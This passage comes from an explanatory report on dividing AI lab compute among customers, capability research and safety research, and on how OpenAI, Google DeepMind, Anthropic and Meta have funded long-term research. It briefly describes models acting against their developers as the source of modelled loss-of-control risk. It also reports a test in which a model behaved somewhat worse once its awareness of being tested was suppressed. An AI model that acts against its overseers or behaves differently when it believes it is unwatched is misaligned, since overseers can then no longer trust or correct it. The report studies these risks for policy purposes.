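φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the laboratory's stock of compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the speedup that researchers get from their own models, which reaches tenfold by the end. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so doubling the pace takes four times the compute.

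Suppose the regulator moves five percentage points of computing power from capability research to safety. Capability research then has 45 per cent instead of 50, and its pace falls to √(45/50), or about 95 per cent of what it was. The laboratory finishes only about 18 days later, partly because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Halving the research share would delay the finish by only about four months.

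Those five points double the safety share. Gan assumes that half of what a laboratory learns about safety comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share makes safety knowledge grow about a fifth faster.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of this in any month, given that it hasn't happened yet, is

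(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is "state risk", which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, because each month gives it new chances to act against its developers. The second part, k, is "step risk", which comes from training a stronger model and is the same however long the step takes. Both grow with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks in the same proportion. At the starting split, safety knowledge grows fast enough to halve both risks every eight months. Doubling the share of computing power spent on safety shortens this to under seven months.

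Slower capability research therefore adds state risk, because the laboratory spends more months exposed to each model, but it also means the laboratory knows more about safety by the time it reaches the next one.

Two limits prevent the regulator from halting everything. The service budget limits customers' losses, in the amount and quality of service, to 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months. The deadline limits delay to 12 months and stands in for a rival.

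### Whether customers or researchers should give up the chips

Extra compute for safety has to come from the chips that serve customers or from those used for capability research. Taking it from capability research maintains current service but delays better models, which taking it from customer service would not do. Capability research would also finish later, so its chips would take longer to become available for other work.

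The loss from that last delay depends on whether customers could use the freed chips. If they can use all of them, their share jumps to 95 per cent at the end of the period. If they can't use them, perhaps because the chips suit training better than serving, their share stays at 45 per cent. Gan compares the sacrifice needed to give safety one more percentage point of compute, starting from a split in which customers have already given up about ten points. "Hazard" here means the monthly danger summed over the whole period.

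| One more point for safety | From customers | From research, if customers can use all the freed chips | From research, if customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Hazard removed per unit of service | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking the point from capability research removes a quarter more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge gets extra time to build up. But the research delay also keeps customers waiting for the freed chips. If they could use all of those chips, they would lose so much from the delay that taking the point from them is the smaller loss, while if they could use none, slowing the research is. The two losses are equal when customers would hold 63.5 per cent of compute after the period ends, and above that share it is better to take the point from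 customers.

A regulator willing to sacrifice more should start taking chips from capability research sooner. As customers lose chips, each further loss hurts them more, while the loss from slowing research doesn't grow in the same way. Once the service budget exceeds about 30 per cent, taking chips from research is the smaller sacrifice, even if customers could use every chip this frees.

### Why the safety work should come early

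If shares stay fixed throughout, raising safety research from 5 to 14.8 per cent of compute, with the whole increase taken from compute used to serve customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Gan lowers it to 51 per cent with the same budget by using the safety compute early. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all chips, and its share falls in stages, returning to 5 per cent when capability is halfway to its endpoint.

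Knowledge gained early is more useful because it reduces every later danger. Gaining it early also takes less from customers, because they give up chips when the laboratory has fewer of them and its models are weaker. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same plan reduces it to 14 per cent. The plan cuts the hazard roughly in half in both cases.

Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the climb in capability, which the laboratory, at full speed, gets through in the last three of the 18 months. A one-year safety project could therefore start when coding is automated and still finish before most of the danger. To be ready in time, the imagined laboratory's three-year programme would have to start about 21 months before coding is automated. This is a good argument for beginning long safety projects now, and it doesn't require a forecast of the exact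 date.

But safety research is often less flexible than Gan's model assumes. In the model, knowledge accumulates smoothly from the first day, and each month's work gives some protection immediately. A foundational programme might give none until its last experiment succeeds. If its steps must be done in sequence, giving it a third of the laboratory's chips in the opening months won't make it finish early. The model therefore supports starting the research early more strongly than it supports giving it a large share of chips at the outset.

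The model also treats capability research as a single activity, in which an experiment for next month's update and the third year of a search for a new training method advance capability in the same way. A laboratory therefore can't use the model to decide how to divide chips between the two.

### What changes when research already takes most of the chips

If capability research starts with more than about 64 per cent of compute, it should pay for extra safety work even if customers could use all the chips it eventually frees. (This figure is a laboratory's research share at the start, so its closeness to the 63.5 per cent that customers might hold at the end is a coincidence.)

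The reason is diminishing returns. Taking one percentage point of computing power from research slows it by 1 per cent when its share is 50 per cent, but by only 0.7 per cent when its share is 73 per cent. With safety at 5 per cent, raising research from 50 to 73 per cent cuts the customers' share from 45 to 22 per cent. Losing one more point then reduces the value of their service by 2.3 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent when their share was 45 per cent.

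When research has less than about 42 per cent of the computing power, the answer reverses again, and the chips should come from customer service even if customers could never use the freed chips. The imagined laboratory, with 40 of its 100 units in research, is below this threshold. If its long programme is safety research, Gan's model implies that it should take the chips from inference and leave the monthly updates alone. Taking five of the 60 units that serve customers would reduce the value of service by about 4 per cent, while taking five of the 40 in research would slow the work by about 6 per cent.

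Anthropic's filing shows that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a company in this position should fund more safety research by slowing its capability research, since its customers already want more than it can supply.

However, the 73 per cent includes free users and staff who use Claude in their own jobs, as well as capability research. Subtracting the most that free access could account for leaves 66 per cent. If 6 per cent of that is safety research, as in the sample week, capability research and internal use together make up about 62 per cent, just below the point where the answer changes. If free access accounts for nothing, they make up about 69 per cent, well above that point. Gan concedes that the true share could be on either side. In 2025 at least 62 per cent went to things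 other than paying customers, so the answer might have been different a year earlier.

How customers value extra service matters even more. The model assumes that four times the service is worth twice as much. If its value levels off faster, customers lose little from the first cuts but much more from later ones, when they have little service left. Gan cites short-run estimates of how demand responds to price that suggest value levels off very fast. On those estimates, the computing power should come from capability research at almost any plausible split. If value levels off more slowly than Gan assumes, it should come from customer service, even when customers could never use the freed chips. So the case for slowing capability research at Anthropic is reasonably strong, but it depends more on how customers value extra service than on the company's accounts.

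### How much depends on the assumptions

The starting risk of 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. That group also judged that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. The best plan in which customers pay then leaves a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe. That chance would be 58 per cent if the pause reduced the risk only to 50 per cent, and 43 per cent if it reduced the risk to 30 per cent.

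Changing the starting risk has little effect on which work should give up computing power, because it raises or lowers the danger under every plan. The productivity of safety research matters much more. If it's a quarter of what Gan assumes and nothing else about the danger changes, the risk at full speed is 98 per cent, and fixed shares within the same service budget reduce it only to 97 per cent, so the laboratory needs better ideas about safety far more than a better split of chips.

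Two assumptions about safety research look particularly doubtful. The first is that better models make capability research ten times faster by the end of the period but don't speed up safety research at all. The second is that a 5 per cent share of computing power produces no more safety knowledge per month when the laboratory has eight times as many chips. Both may overstate the value of doing safety work early. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive during the period before it could make sense to raise its share over time relative to customers' share. Someone who expects AI to speed up all research about equally would expect a larger increase than that.

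The regulator in the model controls only one laboratory, and a fixed deadline can't capture how rivals would react. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from, so the lead would shrink more slowly than people fear. The plans in Gan's main results also use little of the 12 months. Those in which customers pay cause no delay, and the longest delay is five and a half months. That is shorter than the American lead over China but longer than the usual gap between two American companies.

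Plans that take computing power from customers have a different weakness. In the model, the stock of chips keeps doubling no matter how poorly the laboratory serves its customers. That assumption is reasonable for about a year, since Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. After that, lost sales would leave fewer chips for all of the laboratory's work, including safety.

The last difficulty is telling safety research from capability research, since some work, such as training on human preferences, is both. Gan tests a version in which each unit of compute spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. A regulator who fixed the shares without knowing this would leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than necessary. In most cases where the regulator was wrong about something else, such as how productive safety research is, the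 added risk was below 0.3 points. Because of the overlap, spending compute on safety slows capability progress less, so models arrive sooner than the regulator expected. This leaves room for more safety research within the same limits.

### Fixed minimums

A rule that changes with capability is hard to write into law, and most proposals are simpler. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. Companies could keep earning money, and auditors working inside them would check how they divided their compute.

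An older proposal, made by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), called for at least a third of spending on AI research and development to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023 to one safety programme. Applied to compute, a one-third rule would require Anthropic to raise its safety share more than fivefold from the 6 per cent of that July week. But the proposal applies to budgets, which also pay for salaries, so a company could meet much of the target by hiring.

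The table shows the results of applying these rules in Gan's model. The first three rows are Gan's, and the last two are calculated from the same equations. The last row follows the AI Futures Project in assuming that the safety compute helps capability as much as another five points of capability research would.

| Rule | Capability / safety / customers | Finish delayed by | Services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
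|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 / 5 / 45 | – | – | 75% |
| Customers pay, fixed shares | 50 / 15 / 35 | – | 11.5% | 58% |
| Customers pay, safety early | 50 / from over 33 down to 5 / the rest | – | 11.5% | 51% |
| A third of research to safety | 37 / 18 / 45 | 1.8 months | 18–33% | 47% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 5 / 25 / 70 | 10 months | over 100% | 19% |

The one-third rule does well for such a simple rule. It reduces the risk more than Gan's best plan in which customers pay, but it costs customers roughly two to three times as much.

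The minimums reduce risk the most, but customers lose a great deal. They have more chips than before but wait ten months longer for the best models, and that loss exceeds all the services they would have received during the 18 months at full speed. Gan's best fixed shares reduce the risk to between 20 and 28 per cent, and customers lose 69 per cent of those services. Without the assumed help to capability, the minimums would delay the finish by 15 months and miss the 12-month deadline.

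The AI Futures Project also has doubts about fixed shares, because most of the time they gain comes while AI is still fairly weak. The group would rather go slowly near the end, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI is most useful for safety research. When Gan's plans slow capability research at all, they do it mostly at the start. The disagreement comes largely from the assumption that safety research never speeds up. The AI Futures Project is probably right if AI becomes a good safety researcher, because a month near the end would then be worth much more than a month at the beginning. If AI can't be trusted with that work, knowledge that people build up early is the safer protection.

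### Checking what the chips are for

A minimum safety allocation is useless if companies can relabel their ordinary work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would avoid arguments over definitions by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the allocation, with limited exceptions. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay the full cost, while its rivals could use the results. Nelson thought companies spent too little on basic research because others benefited from it, and here the same effect would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research.

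Requiring publication may also push research towards older or simpler systems, because companies won't run experiments on their best models if publishing the results would reveal how they built them. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of 5 per cent and adjusting the exceptions until the work is useful before raising the minimum to 25 per cent. The rule would probably favour foundational safety research, since publishing a general theory of how models acquire their aims reveals fewer trade secrets than publishing a fix to the latest product.

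A company required to devote a minimum amount of computing power to customers could get around the requirement by paying an outside firm to produce training data with its models and counting that as customer service. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers type. Under this agreement, releases would still bring in money but would provide much less information for improving the next model.

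Records of compute use could make these rules easier to enforce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, though its own safety figure relied on approximate labels for a single week. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and purpose. In their example, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute, while customers get 51 per cent. By Gan's equation, that cut would slow capability research by about 45 per cent. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic log couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

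Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer to hold such measures back until they are needed. Under their proposal, the government would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids imposing a minimum that turns out to be unnecessary, but most of the extra safety research would start late. That suits work that capable AI can speed up, but not a programme that needs three years.

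## How have AI companies that sell products treated long-term research?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use at least a fifth of the compute it had secured by then for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. The team it created to lead this work lasted ten months. The team's history is unusually well documented, but OpenAI has treated its capability research differently, and its rivals have made other choices.

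| Company | Who directs research | Long-term work that continued | Long-term work that it cut or left short of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief scientist and chief research officer | Reasoning models | Control of superintelligence, research outside language models |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, who also oversees the Gemini app | Protein structure, weather forecasting | Early publication of AI methods, some freedom to choose projects |
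| Anthropic | Senior researchers, several of them founders | Study of models' internal workings | No publicly known cut of similar size |
| Meta, the owner of Facebook | A chief AI officer hired in 2025 | Some work at its older laboratory, FAIR | Jobs at FAIR |

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI announced a new safety team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gave it four years, and warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, wanted to build an AI about as good as a human safety researcher, check that they could trust it, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. This was foundational safety research because existing methods relied on people to supervise the AI, and Sutskever and Leike expected that to fail once AI became much smarter than its supervisors.

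Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

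Quarterly reviews are a poor fit for a four-year programme because it has to keep its share of resources through sixteen of them. If the chance of keeping that share at each review is 90 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of keeping it through all sixteen is less than one in five. The programme needs somebody senior to defend it at each review. Sutskever had been that person, but he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips got worse after that, while another said the team had been short of them from the start.

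The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. In a reply to US senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work.

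Even on a generous reading, OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of the compute it had "secured" would have given the programme a shrinking share of the company's capacity. OpenAI's finance chief has put that capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 figure. The true share could be higher, because the "secured" compute may have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not received. A company that wants to protect long-term research while it grows this fast has to promise it a share of future compute.

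Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever, and OpenAI then disbanded their team of about 25. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging his former colleagues to change the company's culture.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and didn't dispute the shortage of chips. They described an approach to safety built on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, with more emphasis on the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about making future ones safe. This applies the reasoning behind iterative deployment to research, and someone who accepts it could cut a programme like Leike's without caring less about safety.

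The team produced some results. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor and reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5. In June 2024, after disbanding the team, OpenAI published its researchers' attempt to break GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million recognisable patterns. Kahn's source said the lack of compute had held back more ambitious ideas.

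More safety researchers left over the following months. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman, who joined Anthropic. But Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment research, so the list of departures can make the dispute look more one-sided than it was.

### Research outside the main bet

By early 2026 the complaints had spread to capability research. In February the Financial Times, which had spoken to ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got none,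 or too few to test their ideas. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks.

The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected, although they worked on products. This suggests managers favoured language models over other work more than they favoured products over research. One former employee reported feeling like a second-class citizen next to the company's main bets.

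The best-known departure was Jerry Tworek's. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and was part of the core group behind its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", in particular continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Current models mostly stop learning when their training ends.

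People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and compute, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. A chief scientist at a charity might have refused for the same reason. Product pressure can still matter in such a case, because a wrong decision does more harm to a laboratory that must have the best model every quarter. Such a laboratory has little staff or compute to spare for an approach its chief scientist doubts.

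In a podcast interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek said the problem affects all the big laboratories. He said they all refine the same basic design because they compete fiercely for the best model and need to keep users to justify what they spend on chips. Fixed teams with fixed duties, he said, make it hard to work on anything that falls between them. He also blamed high pay, because people with a lot to lose avoid risky projects.

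Tworek chose slow research even though he still expects AGI by about 2029. He thinks AGI requires continual learning, which current methods don't provide. If he is right, AGI can't be built until that research succeeds.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the Financial Times' account. He said foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects started by individual researchers. He also said that releasing products strengthens research by providing faster feedback, and that OpenAI was confident in its long-term plan to build an automated researcher.

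Chen's claim is hard to believe if he meant a majority of all OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about half of that compute went to serving customers in 2025, so nearly all the rest, including the training of new models, would have to be foundational. But he could well be right if he meant a majority of research compute. Final training runs took only about a tenth of research compute in 2024, and he was counting any long-term question "beyond any single product", which would include how to better train every future GPT model.

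The share of research that counts as foundational depends heavily on the definition. Suppose the imagined laboratory spends 20 of its 40 research units on experiments for the next update, ten on the final run and ten on a long programme. The foundational share is 75 per cent if everything except the final run counts, but 25 per cent if only work with no release attached does. So Chen and the employees whose requests he and his colleagues refused could both be telling the truth.

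### Whether the proofs of 2026 count

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics, which no chatbot customer had asked for, looks like a strong reply to its critics. On 8 September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it released 372 groups of results on open problems, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* added results in geometry, computer science and physics.

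But most of these results took very little research compute. The October collection came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had widened the evaluation because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy. Most results followed a fixed procedure, and each took about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Almost all came from one AI agent and one prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

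OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computation needed to find its ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices the company charged for one of its models. The Navier–Stokes result took 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. Even $10 million would be 0.2 per cent of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A company could therefore produce all these proofs while spending almost nothing on long-term research.

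The foundational work was the capability research that made the model good enough, and it took years. Tworek and his colleagues developed the reasoning approach under the code names Q-Star and Strawberry before OpenAI released it as o1 in September 2024. In July 2025 an experimental successor solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Alexander Wei, who led the small team behind it, called it strictly a research project, unrelated to GPT-5, The Decoder reported. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a set of unpublished research problems in what Pachocki called a week's "side-sprint", mostly by querying a model it was still training, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

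This research was closely tied to OpenAI's products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, Tworek said that the training system behind the olympiad result had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for customers. The ten solutions came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI then put on sale. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's training methods are not specific to mathematics. He values mathematics as a test because it requires long chains of reasoning and its answers can be checked. The proofs partly measure progress towards the automated researcher in Chen's plan.

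OpenAI did keep a long-running line of capability research going, and that research also improved ChatGPT. The results support Pachocki's judgement that language models still had much room to improve. They give little evidence about whether OpenAI would fund a method that might replace those models, and none about its safety research.

Competition also influenced which mathematical problems OpenAI worked on. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours of an effort at Anthropic, and argues that OpenAI wanted the prestige. The rumours probably referred to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who was working on related problems in his spare time with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered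 the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Buckmaster said Anthropic had not officially supported his earlier project with Alpöge, so the company's research budget does not account for everything Alpöge achieved.

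Foundational research is also supposed to produce understanding. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians had found it very difficult to learn anything from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript, although they believed it was correct. A Cambridge-led team later found that the computer-checked proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI calls its October papers a form of "raw research data", has asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them, and has promised to fund workshops.

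That work can succeed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had unpacked the proof within two weeks and that one called its implications "staggering". But universities now do most of the slow part of the research, using their own researchers' time.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind began as a research company and spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group that had helped to invent the transformer. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining their talent and compute would speed up progress. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, became head of the combined laboratory, and its first big joint project was Gemini.

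The laboratory has moved closer to Google's products since then. Google's search engine, office software and phones now use Gemini models, and in October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind. Hassabis, who would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory longer, is therefore responsible for a consumer app as well as research. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that some of his researchers resented having to follow plans they felt others had imposed on them.

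Google also became more secretive. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, told staff that the company would share its discoveries only after turning them into products. Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that authors had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under these rules. Google DeepMind said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

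Secrecy may make Google more willing to pay for foundational capability research, as Nelson's argument implies. But it reduces what everyone else gets from that research, and it may drive away scientists who want credit for their work.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous long-term project, predates the merger. DeepMind began work on it in 2016, won an international contest in predicting protein structures in 2018, and came close to solving the problem in 2020. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. For most of that time DeepMind had no chatbot to sell, so AlphaFold is weak evidence about how Google would treat a similar project today.

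Scientific work has continued since the merger, though not always as openly as before. AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and with drug molecules. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent as Google, had a commercial interest in the system. Google DeepMind at first withheld the code, then released it to academics in November after hundreds of scientists protested.

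Hurricane forecasting is a better example of research that the merger didn't disrupt. Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a global weather model, in 2023, and in June 2025 it opened a site with experimental tropical storm forecasts for the US National Hurricane Center to try. In a preliminary analysis of that year's Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position had less than half the average error of those from the US government's main global model.

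Projects like these may survive because they use few chips. Training GraphCast took 32 of Google's chips about four weeks, or roughly 900 chip-days. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3.6 million chip-days by Epoch AI's lowest estimates, about 4,000 times as many, though the chips were of different kinds. A manager can protect weather research without delaying the next Gemini. Foundational research on a new way to train large models lacks this protection, because testing it properly requires the same chips as the next release.

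Hassabis also says this work continues. In December 2025 he said on the company's own podcast that about half its effort goes into scaling up existing methods and half into innovation, though like Chen he didn't define his terms.

### Anthropic

Anthropic justifies selling products as a way to fund safety research and do it well. In a March 2023 statement of its views, the company argued that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. On this view, safety researchers need access to the strongest models, which cost more to build than donors would give. The company also expected that being at the frontier would give it more influence over rivals and governments.

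Anthropic was more hesitant about releases at first. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. It launched Claude a year later, when the gap between its model and those already public had narrowed. By March 2024 it was advertising Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most common tests. Its reason for selling models hardly changed during this time, but seemed to require less restraint.

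Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, is the best example of long-term safety research in a company that sells products. Anthropic's team has built each step on the one before:

- In 2021 it worked out the mathematics of how information moves through tiny language models with at most two layers.
- In 2022 it explained why a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.
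- In 2023 it separated the 512 neurons of a small model into more than 4,000 patterns, called features, most of which people could recognise.
- In 2024 it found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model on sale at the time.
- In 2025 it traced how features influence one another, and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before it writes the line of verse that leads up to it.

Anthropic then used these methods in testing a release. Before launching Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, researchers found features connected with recognising a test and suppressed them, to see whether the model would behave worse when it was less aware of being tested. In some cases it behaved somewhat worse. The team had taken almost four years to get from the first theory to a safety check on a product, and Anthropic had launched several generations of Claude in that time. So a company can release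 products frequently while also running a long research programme in which each step builds on the last.

This supports only part of Anthropic's argument for selling frontier models. The first steps used models that a university could have trained. The later steps needed a large model, but not necessarily the best one or one that its developer sold. OpenAI's researchers did similar work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released interpretability tools for Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. Sales may have mattered, though, because they helped pay the researchers.

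Anthropic's interpretability programme had two advantages that OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked. It is led by Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, so it hasn't had to depend on an ally who might fall out with the chief executive. Most of the work also needs relatively few chips. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and the trust that elects most of its board make it easier for directors to defend such work, but neither sets aside any chips or staff for it. Safety's share of research compute in the July sample week was 6 per cent, well below the 20 per cent that OpenAI once promised, though the two percentages measure different things.

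### Meta

Meta went furthest in separating research from products, and later in reversing that separation. It founded its research laboratory FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research) in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. FAIR's researchers published freely and chose many of their own projects. They produced PyTorch, which most AI researchers now use to build models, and, in February 2023, the first Llama language model. Meta then assigned later versions of Llama to a product group.

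Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, responded by paying $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hiring its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, and a small, highly paid group that would build the next large models. Wang planned to use FAIR's ideas in that group's training runs.

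In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR but none in the new group. Wang told employees that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility. Meta was spending around $70 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips, so saving money was not the obvious reason for the cuts.

Beliefs about timelines may have mattered more. Zuckerberg had written in July that superintelligence was "now in sight", which makes a laboratory with a ten-year horizon harder to justify. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence and AI must first learn how the physical world works. He announced in November that he would leave Meta to start a company based on that idea. Meta said it would work with him.

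LeCun and Tworek left for similar reasons. Each had helped his company succeed, wanted to explore an alternative to its main method, and worked under leaders who thought the main method would reach transformative AI first. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the strongest doubts about language models, because few people with those doubts would have expected such a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But neither man's idea has failed, since a model can prove theorems and still be unable to learn from last week's work.

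### How far to trust the accounts

People who leave a company have reasons to criticise it. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and LeCun needed investors for a company that makes sense only if Meta's approach is wrong. The executives who answer them have reasons to say that research matters, because saying so helps them recruit researchers. OpenAI also had to justify a valuation of $500 billion.

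An insider's defence of a lab may not last either. In April 2025, former employees told Fortune that FAIR was dying a slow death. LeCun replied that it was at a new beginning, with a renewed focus on long-term goals, but he announced his departure seven months later.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Former employees who spoke out during that time could have lost their shares, so their criticism is more credible, and the silence of others doesn't necessarily mean they approved. Reporters also hear more from people who lost an argument over chips than from those who got what they asked for.

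The most reliable facts are those that neither side disputes. Altman and Brockman didn't deny that Leike's team had been short of compute, people on both sides of Tworek's dispute agreed that Pachocki had opposed his plans, and Wang announced the cuts at FAIR himself. These facts show that foundational research can quickly lose its resources in a company that sells products. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens because they don't know how many long projects these companies started or finished.

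The four years OpenAI gave itself to align superintelligence end in July 2027. It could then disclose how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that compute it had used for this work. Outsiders would learn more from those two numbers than from either Leike's statement or Chen's.

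## What has become of laboratories that put research before products?

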